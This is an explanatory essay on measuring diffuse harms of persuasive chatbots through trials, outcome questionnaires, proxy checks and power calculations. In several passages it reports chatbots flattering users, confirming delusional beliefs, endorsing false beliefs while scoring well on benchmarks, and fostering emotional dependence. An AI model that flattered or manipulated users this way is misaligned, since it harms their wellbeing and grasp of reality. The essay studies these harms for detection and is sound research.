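# Detecting diffuse harms of persuasive AI from usage data and randomized field studies

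## What diffuse harm is and why it is hard to see

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that converse in ordinary language. They run on large language models, systems that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to produce a plausible reply. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in their daily lives by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by over 100 independent experts. Much of that use is practical, but some is personal. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK census and found that a third had turned to AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

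*Persuasive AI* means an AI system whose conversations change what people believe, want, feel or do, whether or not anyone intended it. These effects are often welcome, since people ask for advice in order to act on it. When they are harmful, the harm may be *diffuse*, meaning that it affects many users slightly, or a few out of many badly, and no single case proves it.

### Two shapes, one average

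Diffuse harm takes two forms. In the first, nearly all users may change a little without noticing. They might see their friends slightly less often, or slightly favour whichever option the chatbot mentions first. In the second, a small minority of users may be seriously harmed while most are unharmed. For instance, some may develop *emotional dependence*, in which a person feels they need the chatbot and is distressed when they can't use it.

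The same average effect can come from a small harm to everyone or a large harm to a few. Suppose that researchers score the loneliness of 1,000 users from 0 to 100 and establish that a chatbot raised the average by one point. Every user's score may have risen by one point, or 20 users' scores may have risen by 50 while the other 980 stayed the same. Even an average effect of zero does not rule out harm, because relief for some users can cancel out harm to others. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, and that searching through subgroups produces unreliable findings unless researchers design the search well.

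Rare events also add up on a large service. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and found severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of them. In some of these, Claude had confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The labels mark only the potential for harm, and nobody knows how many people were actually harmed.

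Epidemiologists have faced the same difficulty. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) distinguishes why one person falls ill from why an illness is common in a whole population. In its figures for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had half of all affected children because there were so many of these mothers, though each had a minimal risk. Mothers of 40 and over had only 13%, despite their much higher individual risk. Similarly, a developer who protects only the visibly vulnerable users could miss most of the harm if it is spread across many users at low individual risk.

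### The single documented case

Public concern about chatbots has grown mainly from individual tragedies. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two reported suicides by people who had talked intensively with companion chatbots for weeks or months before their deaths, but cautions that the accounts do not establish causation. Such cases matter because they show that long use can end very badly, and because the transcripts may contain replies that no developer would defend.

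However, a case does not show how common a harm is. If one person in 10,000 goes through a certain kind of crisis each year for reasons unconnected with chatbots, 100 million users will include 10,000 such people every year. Some of them will have been talking to a chatbot the night before, even if it made no difference. A case also does not establish the cause. As Li and colleagues point out, a person who withdraws from friends while using a chatbot more may be withdrawing because of the chatbot, using it more because of the withdrawal, or both. Cases can also hide benefits, because people whom a chatbot helped through a bad week do not appear in court files.

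### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

Developers test a model before release, chiefly by sending it prompts and grading the replies. This works well for catching dangerous instructions, which an evaluator can recognise in a reply. It can miss a user's gradual loss of confidence in their own judgement, which happens over weeks, while each reply may look acceptable.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which uses real conversations to test chatbots for undesirable social behaviour, illustrates the limits of benchmarks. It grades replies to an opening message or, in a longer version, replies within conversations of at most five turns. The earlier replies in those conversations come from ChatGPT rather than the model being tested, so the benchmark cannot measure how a model's own replies change a conversation, let alone their effects over a month. Simulated users make it possible to test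 a model over many sessions, but their simulated distress is not evidence of distress in people. A model can also behave worse and still score well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models made errors such as endorsing false beliefs 10 to 30 percentage points more often, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

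Even tests on people mislead if they stop after one session. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned their 2,028 participants to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", which joked, simulated emotion and tried to build a bond. Participants talked with the model every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But after the month, the wish for future AI companionship was almost 6 points higher among people who had talked with the relationship-seeking versions. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who had one conversation, the researchers found no clear difference in this wish a month later. A one-session test would have overstated the lasting appeal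 of the warmer versions and missed the demand for companionship they created.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying the model as an intervention, much as medical researchers study a drug, by measuring its effects on people.

### What would otherwise have happened

Asking whether a chatbot made someone lonelier means comparing how lonely they are after a month of using it with how lonely they would have been after the same month without it. The difference is the *treatment effect*. The *outcome* is what a study measures in people, in this case loneliness.

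Even a complete transcript cannot show whether a chatbot caused a harm, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared with a different version. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers read as a sign of dependency. They estimated that for every 23 people who talked with a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person would show this pattern. Roughly five of those 23 would have shown it anyway, and nothing in the sixth person's record would distinguish that person from the other five.

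The answer also depends on what the conversations are compared with. Participants who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than participants who discussed politics. The gap was 0.06 *standard deviations* (SD), a unit based on how widely people usually differ on a measure. A shift of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Yet they did no worse than people who had only one conversation, so the emotional conversations may have done no damage and only replaced something better. This second comparison is weaker because it is between two trials, and participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other.

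Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without a chatbot, so they have to compare different groups of people. Comparing heavy users with light users can be badly misleading. In the invented example below, 1,000 people use a chatbot that has no effect on loneliness, but lonely people use it more. Each cell gives the number of people who are lonely a month later.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
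|---|---|---|
| Lonely at the start | 210 of 300 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Not lonely at the start | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Everyone | 230 of 500 (46%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |

The whole gap of 24 points comes from *confounding*, a difference between the groups that would exist anyway but that an observer mistakes for an effect of use. Someone who saw only the bottom row would make this mistake and conclude that heavy use doubles loneliness. Any such gap is the sum of the treatment effect and the confounding, in this case 0 plus 24.

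Comparing people within each row exposes the error here because the imaginary researchers recorded who was lonely at the start. Real researchers cannot record everything, such as a breakup or a lost job that makes a person both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot. And if people began using the chatbot before the study, their first answers may already reflect its effects.

A *randomized trial* deals with all of this at once by assigning people to conditions at random. If a coin flip decides which of the 1,000 people use the chatbot heavily, about 200 of the 400 who were lonely at the start end up in each group. So do about half of those with a recent breakup, even if nobody asked about it. If heavy use has no effect, about 34% of each group is lonely after a month, and the false gap disappears. If heavy use adds three percentage points, the groups come out near 37% and 34%. Chance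 still causes some difference between the groups, so a study needs more people to detect a smaller effect.

Random assignment protects only comparisons between the conditions that researchers assigned. Li and colleagues cite a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that found no significant effects of its assigned conditions, although participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Participants chose how much to use it, so this association is open to the same doubt as the bottom row of the table.

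Public discussion often treats correlation as causation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that a small share of companion app users "show patterns of increased loneliness", which leaves the cause open. The Irish Examiner's *People more lonely and using AI chatbots as companions, says report* instead states that AI companionship "is making some more lonely". The *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, a Virginia state document, distinguishes correlation from causation, finding growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with emotional harms but little population-level evidence that design features cause them.

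### Updates and approval ratings

The chatbot changes while people use it, because from time to time the developer replaces it with a new version for everybody. To build a chatbot, a developer first trains a model on a large body of text and then adjusts it, partly with human judgements. Raters choose which of two replies they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices and uses its predictions as a score to steer the chatbot towards replies people like. Companies also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

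Users' approval is a good guide to the quality of an answer when they can judge it on the spot, as with working computer code. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that approval fails as a guide when people ask a chatbot about their relationships and hard decisions, because what they want to hear often differs from what serves them. Approval is a *proxy*, an easily recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome of interest. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering.

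Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations labelled as having moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. It is less clear how much this affects training. When the researchers used a standard preference-predicting model to choose among replies to 360 invented prompts, the share of problematic replies changed little. This is evidence against the idea that training on approval must make chatbots steadily worse, but it also means that this part of the process does little to prevent problematic replies.

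Harm is also harder to detect when an update reaches everyone. Rose showed that when a whole population has the same exposure, comparing its members reveals only who is susceptible, not the cause. If every user receives a more flattering chatbot on the same day, comparing users may show that lonely people are most at risk without showing that the update contributed to the harm. To detect its effect, some users must stay on the old version, or researchers need good measurements from before the change. Companies have limited reason to arrange either because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, the incentive to invest in safety weakens when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

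### The kinds of evidence

Conversation logs, the stored text of what users and chatbots wrote, record ordinary use on a larger scale than any other source. They can show how often a chatbot flatters users or how often users say they need it, but not what happens to users after the conversation ends. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a way to detect risk factors in chatbot replies, cautions that a detection is not evidence of harm to any individual.

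A company can go further by running an *A/B test*, a randomized trial on its live product that users usually don't notice. If it keeps a random *holdout group* on the old version for months, it can also look for slow effects. The company can see right away what people click and whether they return, but it has to ask them to learn how they are doing.

Outside researchers can recruit volunteers, assign them to different chatbots or different ways of using one, and question them repeatedly. Such trials measure loneliness or dependence directly and support conclusions about cause. But Mitchell and colleagues note that participants drop out, may talk differently when they know someone is reading, and may not resemble people who are unwilling to join.

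When researchers cannot randomize, they can at least survey the same people repeatedly to learn whether heavier use came before or after a change in mood. Sometimes a company withdraws a model or changes a feature for its own reasons and divides users almost at random, which researchers call a *natural experiment*. They can then compare the affected users with similar people whose chatbot stayed the same, if they were already measuring both groups before the change.

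## Choosing what to measure

The choice of outcome can decide what a study finds. Suppose a warmer chatbot leaves people feeling less lonely but seeing fewer friends. Researchers will report a benefit if they ask only about loneliness and a harm if they ask only about friends.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 adults, run jointly by MIT and OpenAI. The trial measured four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and *problematic use*, meaning compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of a person's life. The table lists the questionnaires used in the trial, along with the WHO-5, the World Health Organization's short measure of well-being.

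| Questionnaire | What people answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA-8 (loneliness) | How often they feel, for example, that they lack companionship or are left out | Eight answers from 1 (never) to 4 (often) |
| Lubben-6 (social connection) | How many relatives, and how many friends, they hear from monthly, can confide in and could call on for help | Six answers from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more people); a total below 12 out of 30 suggests a risk of isolation |
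| WHO-5 (well-being) | How much of the past two weeks they felt, for example, cheerful or rested | Five answers from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time); the sum times four gives 0 to 100 |
| "Craving" part of the Affective Dependence Scale, reworded for chatbots (emotional dependence) | Whether they agree, for example, that they always need the chatbot to be available | Answers from 1 to 5 |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Whether they agree, for example, that they lose sleep over it or open it without meaning to | Eleven answers from 1 to 4 |

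### What the questionnaires miss

A person may stop reporting a lack of companionship on the UCLA-8 because they now count the chatbot as company. The relief may be real, but the score doesn't show whether they have lost touch with friends. The Lubben-6 covers friends and relatives directly but coarsely. Someone who used to hear from six friends a month and now hears from five keeps the same score, because one answer covers five to eight people. Meeting a friend once a month instead of weekly doesn't change the score either.

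An advantage of the WHO-5 is that nobody disputes that a higher score is better. Its questions also don't mention chatbots, so people are less likely to guess what the researchers hope to find. But flu, exams and a bad month at work all move the score, and a chatbot's effect may be small by comparison. The score can also miss dependence on a chatbot, because a dependent person can still be cheerful.

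The two chatbot questionnaires have a different weakness because most people score close to the minimum. After a week of use, participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 is the lowest possible score. A person would average 1.20 by answering one step above the lowest option on about two of the eleven statements. Scores this low leave almost no room for improvement, and a small rise in the average may come from a handful of people. The researchers also took these first measurements after participants had used their assigned chatbot for a week, so the baseline already included any effect from that week, and adjusting for it would hide part of that effect. A company that studies its existing users can avoid this by surveying them before the change.

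The scoring also needs care. Fang and colleagues give the range of the problematic use scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 4 in another. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) gives the maximum total as 55, but it should be 44, because there are eleven answers worth at most four points each. Anyone comparing averages across studies should check the form that participants filled in.

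Many dependence scales began as scales for something else. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found questions adapted from scales for smartphone, social media and computer addiction, and in one case fast-food addiction. Some scales add up answers about different things. One combines difficulty in stopping with the feeling that ChatGPT is "like an intimate friend", so two people can get the same score for unrelated reasons. Another has a "functional dependence" score that mostly reflects trust in the chatbot's answers. Researchers also use scales for purposes they weren't tested for.

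*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, gives an example of careful rewording. The researchers replaced romantic partners with AI in the craving questions and had five experts rate the result for relevance and clarity. The experts approved, but their approval shows only that the questions look right, not that people with high scores later come to harm.

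### People who call themselves dependent

One way to check a scale is to give it to people who already say they have the problem. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, gave dependence scales to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, 74 of whom agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Yet this group's overall scores fell on the "disagree" side of every scale. On the statement about always needing chatbots to be available, their median answer was 2.5 out of 5, compared with 1 for everyone else.

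Participants' own accounts help explain the mismatch. Participants wrote about turning to the chatbot constantly, saving time, and handing over their learning and decisions. A programmer who now mostly reviewed code instead of writing it had noticed their coding skills fading. Another participant felt unable to make a decision without consulting a chatbot. Few described longing for the chatbot, and only five used one for companionship.

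Milton and colleagues conclude that the field needs new measures. That seems right for lost skills and confidence, which craving questions were not designed to detect. The study is weaker evidence that the existing scales fail to measure emotional dependence, because many of these participants may not have been emotionally dependent. The label "dependent" was also loose, as participants read in the questionnaire that some dependence is harmless, such as needing glasses to see. The scales did partly work, since people who rated themselves as more dependent tended to agree more with the craving statements, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. A scale like this can still show that one version of a chatbot produces more craving than another, even if it is a poor way to count dependent users.

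### Whether chatbot dependence is a real condition

Neither of the two main manuals of psychiatric diagnosis recognises a disorder of chatbot use. Vasiliu warns that researchers reason in a circle when they take the criteria for a known addiction, replace the activity with chatbot use, and treat high scores as evidence of a new addiction. Prevalence figures have the same problem. One survey Vasiliu cites classed 17% of Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI, rising to 24% a semester later, using five questions adapted from research on smartphones. Such percentages depend heavily on the cut-off researchers choose, and some scales have none. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses an eight-question scale without a clinical cut-off, and *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* treats scores on the same scale as a degree of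 reliance, not as evidence of addiction.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that applied strict definitions of attachment and addiction to 12 studies of chatbots and social robots. The reviewers counted a bond as attachment only if the person wants to stay close to the system, seeks comfort from it when distressed, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. For addiction, they looked for loss of control, neglect of other parts of life, or continued use despite real harm. The studies showed that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but did not establish that the bonds meet this definition of attachment or that people develop a distinct addiction.

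This finding reflects what researchers have measured so far, and it does not show that nobody is addicted. The review is also not exhaustive, because the records of its original search had not survived and the team had to reconstruct its set of studies. Still, the finding is a good reason not to use a questionnaire to claim that some percentage of users are "addicted".

Uncertainty about what to call the problem is a much weaker reason to wait before acting, because a clinician can help someone whose life is suffering without settling that question. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man who had created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT and spent about two hours a day with them, which harmed his sleep and work. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two sisterly characters and dropped the romantic themes, and he improved over the next ten days.

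In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for responding to milder signs. They studied 114 chat histories from 110 adult users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. They looked separately for overreliance, such as compulsive use or deferring to the chatbot on important judgements, and for visible harm. Signs of overreliance appeared in 72 histories (63.2%) and visible harm in 12 (10.5%), so at most one in six of the histories with signs of overreliance also showed harm.

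A company that intervened at every sign would therefore mostly interrupt people with no visible harm. If it waited for harm, it would often act too late and would miss any harm that users never mentioned to the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues propose a graduated response to signs that recur and build up. This is sensible when the first steps are minor, such as having the chatbot stop encouraging a user to rely on it alone. The study does not show how well this would work, because it observed signs and harms together in a small group of volunteers and did not test any intervention.

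The argument over diagnosis matters less for a trial than it might seem. If more people on a new version than on the old one find that they can't cut down their use, the company has a problem even if psychiatrists never recognize it as a disorder.

### Measures that do not depend on self-description

People may not recognise or admit how they use a chatbot. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of students showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversations but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since a student who complains to a chatbot about a bad day may not call that companionship. But a gap this wide is a good reason to also collect evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports.

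*Time with other people* is the most direct check on whether a chatbot is replacing them. With permission, researchers can count calls and messages on a participant's phone. These records leave out the people the participant lives with, so a short diary is a useful supplement. On random days, researchers can ask how many hours the participant spent with others the day before. This is still self-report, but participants report a recent fact rather than a judgement about their lives.

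Wristbands can measure sleep, although they can mistake lying still for sleeping. Chat logs also show who is typing at three in the morning, but not whether the chatbot kept them awake or they were using it because they couldn't sleep.

Payment records give exact figures for *spending*. But a subscription may be worth the money, so the amount is more informative when combined with the person's income, refund requests or later regret.

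What people do when they lose access is the measure closest to the meaning of emotional dependence. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a study that followed 25 Replika users in Norway and found that updates and technical faults damaged trust and set off grief. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when the companion app Soulmate shut down. These accounts come mostly from small groups and online forums, where the most upset people are probably the most likely to post, so they can't show how common such reactions are. During an outage, a company could record how many users keep trying to log in, and ask a random sample how they feel and what they did with the time. Repeated login attempts alone don't establish emotional dependence, because someone with a deadline will keep trying too. Researchers can also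 observe how people say goodbye to a chatbot at the end of a trial.

### Testing a proxy

Companies already record return rate (the share of users who come back within a set time), session length and thumbs-up ratings. These measures cost little to collect and are available for nearly all users, but they can rise for good or bad reasons. A person may return daily because the chatbot is helping them learn Spanish, or because they can no longer calm down without it. A long session may reflect an absorbing project or a night of escalating worry, and a thumbs-up may reward good advice or flattery. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. Kirk and colleagues identified people who came to want the chatbot more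 while liking it less, and return rates would not distinguish them from satisfied users.

Some usage measures may still be better than others. In a study by Milton and colleagues, people who called themselves dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, while the rest typically used them several times a week. Typical session length was the same in both groups. Milton and colleagues note that laws in some US states tie warnings to three hours of use, but their results suggest that how often people use a chatbot deserves at least as much attention as duration.

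A company can find out whether a proxy deserves trust by checking it against what happens to people later. It records the proxy in the first week for a random sample of users and measures their well-being at the start and again after 12 weeks. It also asks about regret, for instance whether they wish they had used the chatbot less over the past month. Then it estimates

later well-being = a + b × (first-week proxy) + c × (starting well-being) + error

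The number b measures how later well-being differs between people who started out equally well but had different values of the proxy. If b is close to zero, the company can learn little about well-being from the proxy. The company should repeat the check on users whose data were not used in the first estimate. It should also look separately at people who were lonely at the start, because the relationship may be reversed for them.

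Confounding can make a proxy predict an outcome, so the proxy must also pass a harder test: a change that moves it should also move the outcome in the expected direction. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack failed this test in the late 1980s, when a trial found that drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

To answer it, a company has to compare many randomized product changes. The figures below are invented.

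| Product change | Effect on return rate | Effect on WHO-5 after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Faster replies | +2 percentage points | +0.4 points |
| Better memory of past chats | +3 percentage points | +0.3 points |
| Daily reminders | +4 percentage points | −0.5 points |
| More flattering replies | +3 percentage points | −0.6 points |

All four changes raise the return rate, but two of them make people worse off, so a team that released whatever increased returns would release those two as well. Real estimates would be noisy, so a company would need dozens of such comparisons before relying on a proxy. It would also need to repeat the test from time to time, because a measure may stop working once product teams start to optimise it. Published tests of this kind for chatbots are hard to find.

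### A worked choice for a warmer chatbot

Suppose a company wants to make its chatbot warmer and plans to compare users of the new version with a holdout group for 12 weeks. It should first check whether the change has also made the chatbot more flattering. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) offer eight statements for rating a chatbot in a conversation, covering uncritical agreement, ingratiating behaviour and excitement. They developed the scale with 877 participants and found that people consistently saw more empathy in chatbots they rated as more sycophantic. If the new version scores much higher on uncritical agreement, the company may want to fix that before testing it on users.

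Researchers then have to choose a *primary outcome*, the one result that will mainly determine the study's conclusion. Measuring everything and reporting whatever changed would be a mistake, because the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of outcomes. If that risk is 5% for each outcome, the risk of at least one false alarm is 19% for four unrelated outcomes and 64% for twenty.

Loneliness, measured with the UCLA-8, is a reasonable primary outcome. A warmer chatbot most obviously offers company, and loneliness is bad whatever one thinks about addiction. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues started at an average of 2.22 on the scale from 1 to 4, so scores can rise or fall. Emotional dependence is more specific to the chatbot, but its scores cluster near the minimum, and a manager could read "I always need it to be available" as praise. The main drawback is that loneliness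 may change slowly, and a study that measured only loneliness could miss an effect like the increased wish for AI companionship that Kirk and colleagues found.

Emotional dependence should therefore be one of the two *secondary outcomes*, which help to interpret the primary one. The other should be hours spent with people, measured with diary questions on random days. The proxy can be the number of times a day that someone opens the chatbot.

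| Role | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Loneliness (UCLA-8) | Before the change and at 12 weeks |
| Secondary outcome | Emotional dependence (reworded craving questions) | Before the change and at 12 weeks |
| Secondary outcome | Hours with other people yesterday | Random days throughout |
| Proxy | Times per day the user opens the chatbot | Continuously, for all users |

If loneliness falls and time with people holds steady, the company has good evidence for releasing the warmer version. If both fall, the chatbot may be replacing friends, and the company should run a longer trial before a wider release. If loneliness stays the same but dependence rises, the company could tone down the features most likely to be responsible and test again. The company should not base any decision on the proxy yet, but it can use the trial to learn whether the proxy predicts loneliness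 at 12 weeks.

The company should *preregister* all of this before it sees any results, by depositing a dated plan with an independent registry. The plan should specify the exact questions and scoring, the date of the final measurement, the smallest change that would matter, how to handle people who stop answering, and any subgroups to examine, such as users who were lonely at the start. It should also state which results would delay the release. Fang and colleagues preregistered their questions and hypotheses and labelled many further analyses as exploratory, so readers can treat those as leads to follow up.

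Preregistration does not stop a company from choosing a measure that it expects not to change, so outsiders need to see the plan early enough to object. If the plan stays in the company's own files, they also cannot tell whether the final report has left out an inconvenient outcome.

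## Working out how many users a study needs

The company with the warmer chatbot has chosen loneliness after 12 weeks as its primary outcome and has to decide how many users to put in each group. If the groups are too small, chance differences between them can hide a real harm.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. An effect normally counts as detected if the study finds a *statistically significant* difference, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, in fewer than 5% of studies. A study that meets these standards has a 20% chance of missing a harm of the size it was designed to detect, and a 5% chance of finding a difference when the chatbot has no effect.

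### The working rule

Let n be the number of people in each of two equal groups and d the true effect in SD. If researchers repeated the study many times, the measured difference would vary around d. The typical size of this variation, the *standard error*, is √(2/n).

A difference is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the study to pass that mark 80% of the time, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 SD below its centre. So

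d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

and therefore

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives the same derivation. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, rounded the numerator up to 16 so that statisticians could do the calculation in their heads. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so an effect of 0.2 SD needs about 390 people per group, 0.1 SD needs 1,570, and 0.05 SD needs 6,280. For 90% power the numerator is 21, so a third more users would halve the chance of missing a harm, from 20% to 10%. A company with millions of users has little excuse for not running the larger study.

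Chatbot researchers often plan for much larger effects. *Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots phrase their replies, put the requirement at 170 to 180 people per group for an effect of 0.30 SD. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends planning for 0.3 to 0.4 SD when earlier studies offer no guide. That is reasonable for a tool meant to improve people's work, but a study with 175 people per group has only about a 7% chance of detecting a harm of 0.05 SD. To be statistically significant, the measured effect would have to be at least 0.21 SD, about four times the true size.

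### What a starting score saves

Some people were lonelier than others before the study began, and this accounts for much of the spread in their final scores. Researchers who measure loneliness at the start can subtract the part of each final score that the starting score predicts. If starting and final scores have a correlation of ρ, the study then needs only 1 − ρ² times as many people, or 36% as many when ρ is 0.8.

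| Effect | No starting score | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 390 per group | 290 | 140 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 1,180 | 570 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 4,710 | 2,260 |

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for a questionnaire. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 0.50 across 464 such correlations from 20 medical trials, with weaker correlations over longer gaps. If a company planned for 0.8 and got 0.5, its power would fall from 80% to about 49%. It can avoid this by surveying a few hundred users twice, 12 weeks apart, before it chooses a sample size.

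### Rare and noisy outcomes

For outcomes that either happen or don't, Lehr uses the same rule with p(1 − p) as the squared SD, where p is the average share across the two groups. Suppose that a new version raises the share of users who go through some kind of crisis from 0.15% to 0.18%. The average is 0.165%, so

n = 15.7 × 0.00165 × 0.99835 / 0.0003² ≈ 287,000 people per group

Among 100 million users, this rise would mean 30,000 more people in crisis. A trial with recruited volunteers is unlikely to be large enough to detect it, so researchers would probably have to run the study on the platform itself.

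A small trial in which nobody has a crisis offers little reassurance. *Missing data as data* describes the "rule of three": if an event happens to none of n people, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. In a trial of 1,000 people, that upper limit is 0.3%, twice the ordinary rate in the example.

Spending is also difficult because it varies so much from person to person. Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large advertising experiments in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* and found that the SD of individual purchases was commonly ten times the average. A 5% change in spending is then only 0.005 SD, and detecting it takes about 628,000 people per group. The experiments typically had more than a million customers, yet according to a World Bank blog post on an earlier draft, only 10 of the 25 had enough power to show whether the advertising had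 any effect.

### Why a small shift can matter

An effect of 0.05 SD is too small for a person to notice, but it can still push many people past a threshold for serious difficulty. Suppose that loneliness scores follow a normal distribution and that this threshold is 2 SD above the average. If everyone's score rises by 0.05 SD, the threshold is only 1.95 SD above the new average. The share of users beyond it rises from 2.28% to 2.56%, which is about 280,000 more people per 100 million users.

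This calculation assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount. The assumption comes from Rose, who argued that a population's extreme cases move with its average. *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (Rose and Day, 1990) supports this argument with a comparison of blood pressure, body mass index, and alcohol and salt intake across 52 populations in 32 countries.

In *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, Penman and Johnson (2006) object that differences between countries do not show how one population changes over time. In Mississippi between 1990 and 2003, the upper end of the body mass index distribution stretched out much more than the lower end moved. Average body mass index still had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of obese people, so a high correlation does not prove that everyone shifted.

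Nobody has established which pattern fits chatbots, and it makes a great difference. The average rises by 0.05 SD in every row below.

| Who becomes lonelier | Share beyond the danger point | Additional people per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.05 SD | 2.56% | 280,000 |
| A random 5% of users, by 1 SD | 2.95% | 680,000 |
| 5% of users, all with below-average loneliness, by 1 SD | 2.28% | None |

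Researchers should therefore also compare how many people in each group score beyond the danger point. This discards most of the information in the scores, so it needs more people. Detecting the even shift this way would take about 46,000 people per group, compared with 6,280 when comparing averages. If a random 5% of people respond strongly instead, 8,700 per group would be enough.

A study also needs fewer users if the company knows in advance which ones are likely to be affected. If all the people who respond are among the loneliest fifth of users at the start, the average effect within that fifth is 0.25 SD, and about 250 people per group are enough to detect it. But a company that studied only this fifth would miss any harm to everyone else.

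### When a result is not significant

A company that finds no significant rise in loneliness has not shown that its chatbot is safe. Even professional researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding and estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles make this mistake.

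A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may be equally compatible with a serious one. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a trial of whether chatbots shift people's values, usefully reports each null result alongside the smallest effect the trial could reliably have detected. The effects of its three chatbots differed by at most 0.145 points, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of 0.372 points or more, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

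A *confidence interval* gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The method for calculating a 95% interval captures the true effect in 95% of studies. An *equivalence test* uses such an interval to support a claim of safety. The company first names the smallest effect that would matter in either direction, then checks whether the data rule out effects that large. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a version in which the effect counts as negligible if the whole 90% interval lies between those bounds. The table below shows invented results with bounds of 0.05 SD in either direction. It gives 95% intervals, which are slightly wider but lead to the same conclusions here.

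| People per group | Measured rise in loneliness | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 SD | −0.23 to 0.33 | Nothing settled |
| 10,000 | 0.01 SD | −0.02 to 0.04 | No significant effect, and any harm is below the bound |
| 10,000 | 0.08 SD | 0.05 to 0.11 | Significant harm, large enough to matter |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 SD | 0.002 to 0.008 | Significant harm, but below the bound |

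The studies in the first two rows both found "no significant effect", but only the larger one gives any reassurance. Lakens calculates that ruling out effects of 0.1 SD in either direction takes 1,713 people per group, if the true effect is zero. For 0.05 SD, the same formula gives about 6,850. A company that needs to rule out only harm of that size, not benefit, needs about 4,950 per group.

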